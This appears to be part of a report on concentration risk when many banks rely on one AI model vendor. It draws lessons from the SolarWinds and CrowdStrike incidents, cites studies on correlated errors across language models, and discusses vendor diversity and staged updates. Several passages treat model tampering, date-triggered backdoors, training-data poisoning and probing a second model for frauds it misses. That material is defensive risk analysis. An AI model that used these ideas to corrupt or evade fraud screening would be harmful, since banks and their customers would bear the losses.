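Sharing information is difficult even for organizations that don't compete. *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, examined the government's response to the SolarWinds attack and another major incident. It found that federal agencies were often slow to share information with one another, and that a central forum for agencies and companies improved coordination.

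### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, software that companies and governments use to monitor their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company as early as January 2019. SolarWinds' *An investigative update of the cyberattack* explains that the intruders altered the automated system that turns source code into a finished product, but not the stored source code itself. They tested the method in October 2019, then hid a means of remote access in updates that the company released between March and June 2020.

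NetSec.News reports that the updates had valid signatures, so customers' systems accepted them. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the altered updates, but SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them. The US government counted roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies, according to SecurityWeek. On either count, the intruders used their access against less than 1% of the customers who had downloaded the updates.

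GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) reports that FireEye, a security company, detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020 and later told SolarWinds that Orion was compromised. By then, customers had been receiving altered updates for up to eight months.

An intruder at an AI vendor could be just as selective, and most clients would then truthfully report that nothing was wrong.

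The comparison does not hold for the evidence available to customers. Orion ran on customers' own machines, where specialists could analyze the altered software. The hidden code also had to contact the attackers' servers, and SolarWinds used records of those contacts to estimate the number of victims. FireEye could find an intruder in its own network, but a bank could search its network thoroughly and miss corrupted fraud scores, because they install nothing there and make no suspicious connections.

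SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own logins, and compares the results, so an intruder would have to alter all three in the same way to avoid detection. A model vendor could similarly run the same weights on separately managed machines and compare their answers, allowing for rounding differences.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's security software works deep inside the Windows operating system. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company released a faulty configuration file, and Windows computers that loaded it crashed. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

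CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch between the 21 inputs the file called for and the 20 the software supplied. Earlier files of the same type had accepted any value for the last input, so the software never had to look it up, and the mismatch passed the company's tests and caused no trouble in several releases. Like a backdoor, it was harmless until a particular condition arose, but nobody had planted it.

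The CrowdStrike outage shows how quickly one supplier's change can spread, but it is a poor guide to how long a corrupted model might go unnoticed. Crashed computers are obvious, and CrowdStrike wanted everybody to know about the fault so that they could fix it.

The repair was also very different. CrowdStrike corrected the fault at its own end in just over an hour, but withdrawing the file didn't revive computers that had already crashed. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reported that staff had to apply the recommended workaround to each computer by hand unless their organisation could automate it. About 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online by 29 July, ten days after the fault.

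### Whether a second vendor helps

Splitting 50 banks evenly between two vendors makes it much less likely that all of them will be affected at once. If each vendor has an independent 1% chance of being compromised each year, all 50 banks would be affected together about once in 10,000 years, compared with once in 100 years if they all used one vendor. The annual chance that at least 25 are affected roughly doubles, to 2%, and the average number affected stays at 0.5 a year. But the two vendors may rely on the same serving software or host. If one compromise in ten came through something they shared, all 50 banks would be affected together roughly once in 1,000 years.

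Variety might be worthwhile even without attacks. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a more accurate ranking from a vendor. One firm chooses first, and the other hires the highest-ranked remaining applicant on its list. If both use the vendor's ranking, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, without a separate judgement that might correct a mistake.

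Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, there are levels of accuracy at which each of two firms does better using the vendor's ranking, whatever the other does, yet both would do better on average if neither used it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper bound on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. Both results concern uncorrupted rankings and firms that compete for the same people. They may apply to banks competing for the same borrowers, but not to fraud screening, where one bank's correct decision takes nothing from another.

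A second model is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and different models often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models tended to share more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

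Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm chose a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants in that model's ranking. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, only about 0.3% would have got none.

More recent tests have had similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, whereas human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

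Voting among models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but it was often outvoted. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the share that the overlap between pairs of models would predict. That percentage is uncertain because it represents only 17 problems.

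*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula that a bank could use to estimate how much a second model would help. If two fraud models miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of fraudulent payments, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each miss 3% of frauds and their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.09% of frauds, so the second model catches 97% of the frauds that the first misses. If their misses have a correlation of 0.26, both miss about 0.85% of frauds, and the second model catches only 72% of the frauds that the first misses.

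The 0.26 is the average correlation between models from different families in tests where Gorbett and colleagues used the internal activity of 15 open models to judge whether claims were true. The average for models from the same family was 0.36. But pairs from different families accepted the same false claim almost as often as pairs from the same family, 8.9% of the time compared with 9.8%, and slightly more often when the models were read another way. For ordinary mistakes, a bank may therefore gain more from choosing an accurate second model than from choosing one from a different family.

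Tampering with one vendor's model is different because it leaves the other vendor's model unchanged. In the same example, the second model would catch about 98% of the frauds that the first model misses only because of the tampering. An attacker who could test frauds on the second model in advance would need about 45 attempts, on average, to find one that it also missed. The second model loses this advantage if both models were trained on the same poisoned web pages.

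A bank that doesn't want to send every request to two vendors can keep the second as a fallback. This costs less but only helps once someone discovers the problem. The bank also has to keep its prompts and tests up to date for a model it rarely uses, and the second vendor needs enough spare capacity for many banks to switch on the same day.

### Staged updates and shared repairs

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty configuration file went through a separate channel without these protections. CrowdStrike has since started sending such files to a small test group first and then to progressively larger groups, pausing between stages to look for problems. Customers can also decide when and where to install them.

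Clients of a hosted model can have a similar gap in their protection. A client that chooses a fixed model version may still receive changes to the vendor's system prompt, routing or serving code, so the vendor has to stage those changes too to get the full benefit of staged updates.

A staged rollout needs longer stages to catch wrong answers than to catch crashes. The vendor would need about 5,200 checked decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 2.0% to 2.5%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If each bank checked 2,000 decisions a month, this would take about 11 weeks with one bank in the first group, or about 16 days with five. Anthropic normally tries changes on a small group first, but this did not prevent its faults in 2025.

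Releasing an update gradually also partly solves the problem of comparing banks that use the same model. If half of them still have the old version, their error rates are a baseline for the other half. A difference between the two groups could expose a poisoned update before it reached every bank.

A staged release does not protect against an intruder who bypasses the release process and loads new weights directly, as happened at Prime Intellect. A backdoor triggered by a date could also stay inactive until the update had reached every client. If the update fixes a security flaw, a slow release leaves the last group exposed for longer, so vendors may have to accept shorter stages and weaker checks for urgent fixes.

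Once somebody has found an alteration, a shared model is much easier to repair than 50 separate ones. The vendor can reload the correct weights or restore the approved prompt, and every client then receives normal answers without installing anything. Fifty banks with separate altered copies would need 50 repairs, and the least experienced bank might take far longer than the vendor.

The disadvantage is that all the clients have to wait for the vendor, which, as Leytes points out, determines how long a repair takes. Afterwards, all 50 banks would search for their own bad decisions at the same time, probably with help from many of the same outside specialists.
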